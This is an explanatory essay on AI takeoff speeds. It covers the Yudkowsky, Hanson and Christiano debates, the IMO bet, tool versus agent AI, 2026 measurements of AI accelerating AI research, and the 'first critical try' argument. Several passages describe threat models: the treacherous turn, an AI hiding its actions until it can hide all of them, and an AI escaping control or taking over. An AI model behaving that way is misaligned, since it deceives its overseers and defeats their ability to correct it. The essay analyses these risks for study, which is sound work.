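In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It became superhuman in three days without studying any human games, and it was stronger than every earlier version of AlphaGo. Its design was also simpler, with one neural network instead of two.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson on three points. First, DeepMind discarded centuries of accumulated human knowledge of Go and got a better player. Second, a single laboratory had pulled far ahead, although Hanson expected AI to need components from many companies. Third, in about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing any human. None of this required an AI to improve its own design. Yudkowsky admitted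 he had not foreseen such speed and would have lost money betting against it.

Hanson replied that computer science had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists and fit lines to data far better than anyone can, and AlphaGo Zero added one more such tool. Most useful software combines many of these tools, and programmers have more trouble managing the resulting complexity than choosing the right few tools. He thought a system with abilities as broad as the world economy's would be complex too, as the human brain seems to be, so finding the last simple tool would not let one team leap ahead.

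This reply is reasonable for Go, which has fixed rules and lets a program generate unlimited practice. But Hanson treated AlphaGo Zero as almost no evidence, and several readers thought it deserved more weight. One of them, who found Hanson's view more convincing than Yudkowsky's, said the evidence would favour Yudkowsky if scientists came to agree that the human brain is simple and uniform, or if AI systems kept gaining ability over many years without becoming more complex.

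Large language models have since come close to meeting the second condition. Developers use much the same kind of network to write code, translate and solve mathematical problems, and have improved it largely by adding data and computing power. This counts against Hanson's picture of thousands of separately built modules. So does the pace of progress, since he estimated in 2017 that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates. But language models learn from an enormous store of human writing, which fits his emphasis on content better than AlphaGo Zero did. No single laboratory has left the others behind, which supports his main point.

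### Christiano's slow takeoff

Christiano (2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Similarly, he expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. His argument does not depend on Hanson's modules or on human-level AI arriving slowly.

World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%. World output has never grown at close to either rate.

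Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore seem very fast to anyone living through it. Suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the economy doubles in four years, then two, then one, it is eight times as large after seven years. If the pattern could continue without limit, every later doubling would fit into the eighth year. This is the same kind of curve as the one for Yudkowsky's simulated engineers, but with a long, visible early stretch.

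The word "slow" has confused people enough that one post is titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Christiano thinks weaker AI will transform the world before powerful AI exists, so his slow takeoff can bring large effects sooner than a fast one would. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares a gradual takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though it has no sudden steps. It reports researcher Tom Davidson's estimate that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

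Christiano argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as much impact. If both claims are true, somebody will build and use the worse version first, and the world will already have changed a great deal by the time the better one arrives. He thinks most technologies have followed this pattern and names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

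Christiano considered the gap between humans and chimpanzees the best argument on the other side. If an AI slightly worse than the first powerful one were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless, and the next version might take over the world. Christiano replied that natural selection wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so simple changes could still greatly improve those skills. AI companies do try to make their systems useful and would make any simple change that helped. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that forgets to set up a sales department, then sees its sales leap when it finally does, only because it had overlooked something obvious for years.

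Yudkowsky answered that human brains did not evolve to do physics either, but to chip stone axes and outwit other humans. He took this as further support for his idea of a threshold in general intelligence. But it doesn't settle whether AI developers would cross such a threshold suddenly or pass through useful intermediate versions. Christiano's reply weakens the analogy but doesn't show that AI must progress smoothly. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

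### The 2021 conversations

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed these arguments on Discord in September 2021. Yudkowsky first objected to measuring a takeoff by economic output. He expected the economy to keep growing at its usual rate until an AI killed everyone, because regulation would keep most weaker AI from having much effect. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the time went to getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little.

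He also denied that a technology 95% as good as another must have nearly the same impact. He could think of no cryptocurrency that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled 10% as many transactions. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% slower than their first successful aeroplane. Fermi's nuclear pile came close to criticality only an hour before reaching it.

Christiano answered that progress is easiest where few people have tried. In Go, individual programmers had written many of the best programs, and then a large laboratory entered the field and made a jump worth a few years of ordinary progress. He expected companies to be spending hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars on AI by the time it became dangerous. By then they would have made the easy improvements, and a newcomer would find it hard to get far ahead.

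He then asked when AI would overtake people at AI research. He thought this should happen when AI is improving the field about as fast as people are. Suppose human researchers make one unit of progress a year, and AI's contribution doubles every year.

| Year | Progress by people | Progress by AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
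| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

In this example, research is already 50% faster in the year before AI catches up. A takeoff could come without warning only if AI's contribution to research grew from almost nothing to far more than people's in a very short time. Christiano saw no reason for AI to overtake people only once it could double its capability in ten seconds instead of a year. If one system could take off in a day, he said, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and would have taken off first.

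Yudkowsky did not accept that "progress" could be measured this way. He asked whether AI would have to speed up journal editors too before Christiano's condition was met. Christiano said he meant the output of the whole field, including whatever slowed it down in practice. He suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how much results improve for a fixed budget. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, he proposed tracking how well AI could advance AI research without human help. Yudkowsky still thought that at some high enough level, progress would take off as it had when humans evolved.

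Christiano conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds. His prediction of gradual growth depends on people using each improvement soon after it becomes available. A long ban on automated research could therefore make a later takeoff more abrupt.

Yudkowsky's best reply concerned secrets, the investor Peter Thiel's term for useful facts that could be discovered but that few people know. Christiano's picture requires many investors to know which kind of research leads to powerful AI and to fund all of it as soon as it becomes worthwhile. Yudkowsky thought major inventions often came from a small group working close to, but outside, the area that received most of the money. Before AlphaGo, many companies were investing in better software, but only one medium-sized team, using Google's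 special chips, was trying to build a system like it.

Both views match some of what has happened since. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that his model more or less ruled out trillions of dollars going into AI before the end. Companies now spend hundreds of billions a year on it, much as Christiano predicted. But Christiano also expected the chipmaker Nvidia to lose ground as rivals competed for its profits, and Nvidia kept its lead for years in a well-funded industry. The world economy has not yet doubled within any four-year period, so nobody can say that Christiano's slow takeoff has begun.

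Christiano's forecast also depends on timing. Yudkowsky asked what would follow if AI transformed the world in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano replied that some of his important assumptions would have been wrong and that he would not have much confidence in the prediction. The sooner powerful AI arrives, the less time companies have to build the crowded, heavily funded industry that his argument relies on.

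### A bet on the mathematics olympiad

Christiano kept pressing Yudkowsky for predictions they could check. He thought it unfair to say that events had surprised the gradualists without saying in advance what would happen. Yudkowsky replied that their stories differed mainly about the end, and that until then both would extrapolate the same straight-line trends. They also disagreed about evidence that appeared during their talks. In November 2021, Yudkowsky told Christiano that EfficientZero, a program reported to learn Atari video games from unusually little practice, seemed to flatly contradict Christiano's view.

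Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one clear disagreement, over how likely an AI was to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives his estimate as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than the steady growth of models.

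In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Yudkowsky won. He had given this result twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted both equally would now have reason to favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Christiano thought it reasonable to shift less than that, because neither had studied the question carefully.

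The result is weaker evidence about takeoff than the size of Christiano's planned update suggests. He had noted that few people were working on automated theorem proving in 2021, so a jump there would not contradict his claim about crowded fields. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Two companies also reached the same score in the same month, which does not look like one project gaining a large lead over the rest.

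### Studying the methods people already use

If weaker systems come first and resemble the powerful ones, researchers can study alignment on them. Christiano made a case for this in his 2016 essay "Prosaic AI Alignment". He called powerful AI "prosaic" if people built it with roughly the methods they already had, such as large neural networks trained by reward, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He thought people might well build such a system, and that nobody knew how to align one.

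Researchers have practical reasons to work on this possibility. They can examine a real method and see how it fails, whereas MIRI had to guess which features of an unknown machine would matter. Prosaic AI could also arrive sooner than AI that needs new ideas, which would leave less time to prepare for it. And if researchers find that they can't align current methods, they will have a concrete reason to ask developers to slow down.

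The essay's approach does not require a slow takeoff, since a sudden jump might come from a company scaling up a familiar method. But a slow takeoff makes the approach much more attractive, because researchers could try a technique on one generation of systems, find out what went wrong, and improve it for the next. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that people who expect a slower takeoff should spend less effort on getting every technical detail right beforehand and more on helping governments and companies steer a stream of new technologies.

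Yudkowsky agreed that there would be earlier systems but expected people to learn the wrong lesson from them. In the 2021 exchange, he imagined an AI that only partly understands its situation and avoids some of the things its operators would object to. The operators are pleased that it has learned what they consider bad. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions would have reason to do nothing suspicious until it could hide all of them. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn. Whether gradual progress gives people more than one try depends largely on how well they can detect it, and Christiano's approach at least lets researchers practise detecting it on earlier systems.

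### Tools before agents

Karnofsky had reached a similar conclusion in 2012 without forecasting how fast AI would improve. He was evaluating the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, as a potential recipient of donations. The year before, GiveWell (2011) had published his discussion with Jaan Tallinn, who hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it strayed from expected behaviour. Karnofsky compared such work to trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

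Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made three main objections to the institute's view of AI. He thought an AI built to pursue even a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous, because its makers would be relying on an untested theory. He also thought the institute's scenario required many separate things to be true at once. His best-known objection was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

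*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. It displays a good route but does not take control of the car, so a driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or ask for another. An agent would calculate the same route and then drive it. Karnofsky expected people to build very powerful AI as a tool first. They could compare its suggestions with what they knew, correct its mistakes, and use it to work out whether an agent would be safe.

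Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, conceded in a comment on Karnofsky's post that the institute had not written a clear answer to the point about tools, though he thought the objection was wrong. Yudkowsky answered it in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, arguing that Google Maps is safe because its task is simple. A driver can see on a map whether a route leads to the airport. A plan to cure a disease or reform an economy might have millions of consequences, too many for anyone to read. The AI would have to choose which ones to show, and to choose well it would need to know what people care about, which is already much of the alignment problem.

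This answer is convincing for a tool far more capable than its users, but much less so for the weaker tools that would come before it in a gradual takeoff. People could still check most of those tools' suggestions and notice which kinds of plan they described badly. They might also keep to questions whose answers are easy to verify, such as a proof or a chemical they can test in a laboratory.

Karnofsky's proposal has a practical weakness that neither man's argument removes. A tool that waits for a person to approve every step is slower and less profitable than an agent that does the whole task. Companies already let language models browse the web, run code and complete long tasks with little supervision, although no one yet fully understands how these models work. People can learn a great deal from weaker systems before handing over control, but only if developers are willing to wait while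 they learn.

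## Does AI improve itself fast enough for a hard takeoff?

AI companies now use language models for a growing share of their own research, which gives direct evidence on a question that Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom could argue about only by analogy. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was improving them about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. The loop of self-improvement that Good described in 1965 has therefore probably begun, though people still do part of the work. A hard takeoff would also require the loop to keep accelerating and to run much faster than it does now.

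### Saving time on a task and speeding up research

People who discuss this evidence often confuse the time AI saves on a task, the speed of a whole research programme, and the feedback from better AI to faster research. Only the feedback determines whether growth keeps accelerating, and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code, and AI makes them ten times as fast at it. A project that took 100 hours now takes 50 + 5 = 55, so the research goes 1.8 times as fast. If the code took no time, the research would still go only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic reached this limit when Claude began writing most of the company's code and human review became the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

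This makes the volume of code a poor guide to the pace of research. Infobae (2026) reported from Anthropic's October securities filing that daily code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. One commenter on an estimate by METR researcher Thomas Kwa noted that if research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half the time, code output can't more than double without waste. After a 45-fold rise, then, engineers are probably using far more code for each result, or much of the extra code is worth little.

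Researchers' own impressions are unreliable too. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved a lot since then, but METR (2026) had trouble repeating the trial because many programmers refused to work without AI. Those who refuse probably gain the most from it, so leaving them out makes the measured speed-up too small. In a separate review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey to argue that its models were far from automating research.

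### How much of the work AI can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users about $23,000.

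OpenAI does not treat these figures as a measure of overall progress. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) says that research has many possible bottlenecks and that its overall pace probably won't rise as fast as the measures of activity. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The rise is striking, but the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. Claude's share of the work also can't be converted into a speed-up without knowing how much longer people would have taken to do that work, or whether they would have done it at all.

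METR's "time horizon" measures the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. In March 2025, METR had reported a doubling time of about seven months over the previous six years, so growth has sped up.

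A model that can do a 27-hour task does not necessarily make research 27 times as fast, and METR found that models did much worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next may depend more on this kind of judgement than on programming.

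### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast Anthropic's whole programme was moving. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method and results.

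The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared Anthropic's progress on the index since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of handling the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggested that earlier scores might understate the abilities of Anthropic's models, which would exaggerate their recent growth, or that other developers might tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, if only public models are counted, a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace could explain the results. Anthropic's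 unreleased models make a sustained change look more likely.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, rather than 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models did not explain the change. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

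Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks but could not publish them. METR had reason to be careful about its reputation and criticised the redactions, so its judgement deserves some weight, though it is a single judgement about one company over one year.

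The estimate has already had a practical consequence under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. In its amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

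### Why doubling progress takes much more than double the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's figure to estimate how much AI is speeding up researchers. AI capability depends on software and on training compute. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of growth a year. To double the total from two to four while compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, so it must improve three times as fast. If software normally contributes two units for every one from compute, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty in METR's estimate.

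Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, the rate of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5.

If experiment compute stays fixed, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She means that each researcher does ten days of work in a day, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate.

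Her figure is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported informally, but other models of research give different figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that doubling overall progress takes about a fivefold speed-up, and that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eightfold. Anthropic had earlier suggested that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or about fortyfold. A twelvefold speed-up would therefore be more than enough to double progress by Redwood's estimate, but far too little by Anthropic's.

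Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's attribution of 80% of that acceleration to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs quadruple, progress also quadruples, with labour contributing a factor of 2.1 and compute a factor of 1.9. After accounting for compute's contribution, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

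METR's finding about training compute doesn't address his point, since experiments use separate computing power. Whether progress comes from better code or more computing power matters for a hard takeoff, because AI can write better code in an afternoon but can't build a data centre that fast. If Anthropic doubled its pace partly by moving computers from other work to research, it can repeat that only until it runs out of computers to move.

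### When the loop sustains itself

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has tried to work out when better software alone could keep progress accelerating. In its models, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency also doubles the research done each month. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

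The doublings get shorter and the loop sustains itself if r is above 1, while they get longer if r is below 1. This resembles the threshold at k = 1, but r measures the gains from research directly against the rising difficulty of finding them. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000 times the efficiency) |
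|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 13 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 months |

Forethought's central guess for r is about 1.2, with a plausible range of roughly 0.4 to 3.6. The loop is therefore slightly more likely than not to sustain itself, but the range includes values at which progress would fizzle out and values at which it would accelerate explosively. Even at 1.2, a thousandfold gain takes more than a year and a half if the first doubling takes three months. A takeoff in weeks would need a much higher r or a much faster first doubling. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), also from Forethought, gives about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

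The need for experiments could weaken the loop. In the model Tadepalli uses, doubling AI labour while experiment compute stays fixed multiplies research output by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If research instead needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, extra labour soon adds nothing. Forethought replies that more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that AI could choose experiments better and learn more from small ones. This reply is persuasive for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but much less so for ideas that work only at the largest scale, because a company with fixed hardware can run no more of those tests than before.

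Training new models also takes time, which limits how quickly AI can improve itself. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, and Forethought concluded that retraining would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. Developers can also improve the tools and instructions around a model without retraining it, though nobody knows how much improvement that would bring.

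Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding is consistent with a fast takeoff, but Anthropic redacted the detailed evidence on bottlenecks.

### What forecasters conclude

The AI Futures Project, known for its "AI 2027" scenario, shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

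If both milestones came within a year of each other, the takeoff would be hard or close to it. But the main evidence for the update was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the update doesn't independently confirm METR's finding. If METR's figure were nearer 1.1, much of the reason for the update would disappear.

Cotra reaches a similar date by extrapolation, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive projection leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who projects from Anthropic's figures on Claude-led research that Claude will lead most of the work by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Todd's projection rests on a few months of ratings produced by Claude models, and the last tasks to automate may be the hardest. However, earlier forecasts were too cautious. According to Mowshowitz,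 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect rapid progress but don't assume it will end in superintelligence. They accept that AI might automate AI research, but see a "growing chasm" between AI systems' performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also think changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly AI affects the world.

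The measurements partly support this view. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. METR's index also covers well-specified tasks. But AI research involves much programming, and developers can measure whether a change made a model better. AI might therefore speed up its own development for some time before it became good at running a school or a court. Slow adoption elsewhere would limit AI's effect on the economy without necessarily slowing its self-improvement.

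### How the 2008 and 2014 predictions compare

Yudkowsky was right to expect AI's feedback on its own development to differ in kind from the feedback in Engelbart's laboratory. He estimated that better computers alone would barely have helped Intel's engineers. AI that does part of the research, however, seems to have doubled Anthropic's pace in about a year. This is also evidence against Hanson's expectation that the gains from self-improvement would stay small compared with everything else a company depends on.

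However, this loop looks little like the one Yudkowsky described. He pictured an AI rewriting its own source code, possibly within hours. Today's models help large teams of people train new models, which takes expensive computers and time-consuming experiments. A reader who replied to "Hard Takeoff" described something closer to this. Progress has also spent at least a year in the narrow range between stalling and exploding that Yudkowsky called a "keyhole". He could fairly answer that the early part of an explosion would look the same.

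Bostrom's account fits better. Investment has risen before the crossover, as he expected, and AI is overtaking researchers on one task after another, as he thought it might. His hardware overhang is harder to find, because companies already use enormous amounts of computing power and still want more for experiments. Recalcitrance, his term for how hard an AI is to improve, is still largely unknown, as the range of Forethought's estimates for r shows.

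Christiano predicted that AI would noticeably speed up research before it surpassed people at it, and this is what the companies report. But he defined a slow takeoff in terms of the world economy, so a doubling of one laboratory's pace does not test whether takeoff is slow in his sense. The evidence still favours Hanson on locality, since OpenAI also reports a growing contribution from its agents.

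### The measurement that would decide it

The most useful measurement would be how long each doubling of software efficiency takes, excluding gains from extra chips. Researchers could track the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability, and record the human labour, AI labour and experiment compute behind each improvement. If AI did most of the work and each doubling took less time than the last on fixed hardware, the self-improvement would be sustaining itself. If each doubling took longer, progress would depend on new chips and data centres, and a takeoff in weeks would be very unlikely.

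A faster but constant rate of progress would not be enough to show that AI improves itself fast enough for a hard takeoff. METR's factor of 1.9 compares two periods, and the same average could come from one jump in October 2025 or from a rate that rose every month. A single jump would give Anthropic a permanently faster pace, while a rising rate might be the start of an intelligence explosion. A few more data points would help distinguish the two, provided that models don't reach the maximum scores on the benchmarks first. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are getting close to that limit.

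The researchers would also have to include work whose quality is hard to check, such as choosing a research direction, since a loop that improves only at programming could stall on such work. Even then, r could start above 1 and fall below it later, just as k could. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people may be unable to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance. Companies hold most of the relevant data and choose what to release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that no AI can yet design its own successor without people and that such an AI isn't inevitable, but outsiders can't see the estimates of algorithmic progress that would help them judge how close it is.

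## Would gradual progress give more than one try?

The measurements so far don't show that a hard takeoff is coming. If AI improves gradually, people will have years of experience with weaker systems before they build one that could escape their control. Many of MIRI's critics think this experience would count as more than one try. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that however slowly AI improves, some system will be the first that could win if it turned on people, and nobody will have tested an AI in that position before.

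### The first system that could win

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", which is on MIRI's website, lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would kill everyone. Yudkowsky thought human scientists could solve every problem on the list if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that they would not have the chance to fail on the "first critical try".

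Yudkowsky illustrated this with the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used a function called the sigmoid to set how strongly each artificial neuron responds. Researchers eventually found that a simpler function, the ReLU, worked better. He supposed that a textbook from the future would contain similarly simple and reliable solutions for alignment, but that people would have to make the critical try with the equivalent of sigmoids. Researchers could keep using sigmoids for decades because a poor network did little harm.

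In their 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into two periods, Before and After. In the Before period, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who want to change its goals. In the After period, it would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. People therefore have to align AI while it is still weak, and the alignment has to last once it is not.

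The book's online supplement compares this to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. Someone might first make Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still beat him up, so he has little to gain by misbehaving. In the mock test, he never faces the different kind of temptation a real dictator would, such as ordering the army to intimidate parliament.

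Researchers could try to convince an AI that it had a real chance to take over, to see what it would do, or they could read its internal states to predict its behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both methods depend on a theory of how the AI thinks, and that the first real test of this theory would come after the AI was powerful enough to take over. They grant that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with some space probes, but only when they understand the machine very well.

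None of this mentions how fast AI progresses. Commenting on computer scientist Boaz Barak's 2025 essay *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Yudkowsky wrote that moving continuously from Before to After "does not change the need to generalize across them".

If any AI ever becomes able to take over, one will be the first, almost by definition. But lessons learned before then may still apply afterward, because two environments can differ and still be alike in the ways that matter. As one commenter pointed out, a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

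Yudkowsky and Soares give a specific reason to expect an AI to behave differently once people can no longer correct it. The reason is Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI with bad goals behaves well until it is powerful enough to act on them. But an AI with good goals should behave well both before and after that point, so the dispute is about whether people can tell the two kinds of AI apart while they can still correct either one.

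### Getting it right without practice

The idea of a single try also helps explain why MIRI worked on formal theory. Alex Zhu's 2018 LessWrong post *Another take on agent foundations* described that work as an attempt to formalise "zero-shot reasoning". In machine learning, a system performs a task "zero-shot" if it has seen no examples of it. Zhu meant thinking through something new and complicated, with good grounds for confidence that it will work on the first try. The number of spacecraft that exploded before reaching space suggests that people usually need a few attempts.

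Zhu argued that taking extra care is not enough, using a plan with twenty parts. The planners believe that each part has a 99.9% chance of working, which gives the whole plan a 98% chance. But they have overlooked problems that reduce three of the parts to 80%. The real chance of success is

0.999^17 × 0.8^3 ≈ 0.50.

Normally, the first failure would reveal the weak parts of a plan. Planners who must not fail even once have to find those parts by thinking, and more thinking won't help if they keep overlooking the same things.

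One commenter, who had worked with reinforcement learning, doubted that mistakes in changing an AI would be so serious, because bugs usually make a system worse at its task without making it dangerous. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had a bug that penalised it for reaching level 25, but it still played well. An AI could also test each change on a copy of itself and reject the change if the copy did worse.

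Another reader replied with the example of EURISKO, a program that sometimes damaged itself so badly that its programmer had to notice and restart it. A bad change to the part of an AI that evaluates changes might disable the check that should catch it. Zhu was more worried about parts of an AI that develop goals of their own and perform well in order to gain influence. Because they perform well, rejecting changes that lower performance would not remove them. The commenter shared this worry but doubted that a theory of zero-shot reasoning would help with it.

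They also disagreed about what people should build. Zhu had in mind an AI that would pursue human values competently for a billion years. The commenter advised against building that, and suggested an AI that helps people with what they want at the time and keeps learning from them, so that they can correct it as they go.

Zhu conceded that zero-shot reasoning would probably matter little for the first AGI. He wanted it for a later system that might go through an intelligence explosion, doing the equivalent of millions of years of human thought in a year or less. He gave a slow takeoff a 20% chance, and thought his proposed research would probably be unhelpful in that case, because a stable society would have plenty of time to do it later. His reason for starting on the formal theory immediately therefore largely depended on a hard takeoff, even though the idea of one critical try does not.

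### Whether the 2025 book needs a fast takeoff

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier argued that the book's case still depends on a fast takeoff. She noted that it spends only two sentences of its introduction on the idea. If AI progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she argued, people will have "more than one shot at the goal", because the systems they study will be enough like the ones that follow. After seeing an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky told her that his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff. She disagreed because, without a radical break between old and new systems, she saw no reason why every attempt at alignment had to fail.

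Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, whose title abbreviates the book's. Harms compared the first superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers discover too late for a second attempt to deflect it. People already have spacecraft and a lot of relevant knowledge, but they still get only one attempt. Similarly, failures with weaker AI would teach people about a related and probably easier problem. Harms wanted a long period of such learning but didn't think it counted as a second try at the harder problem.

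Harms also thought Collier had misdescribed Yudkowsky's opinion of current alignment research. She had written that he considered it irrelevant to superintelligence, but according to Harms, he considers it insufficient. The difference matters because relevant work can add up, and gradual progress allows more time for that.

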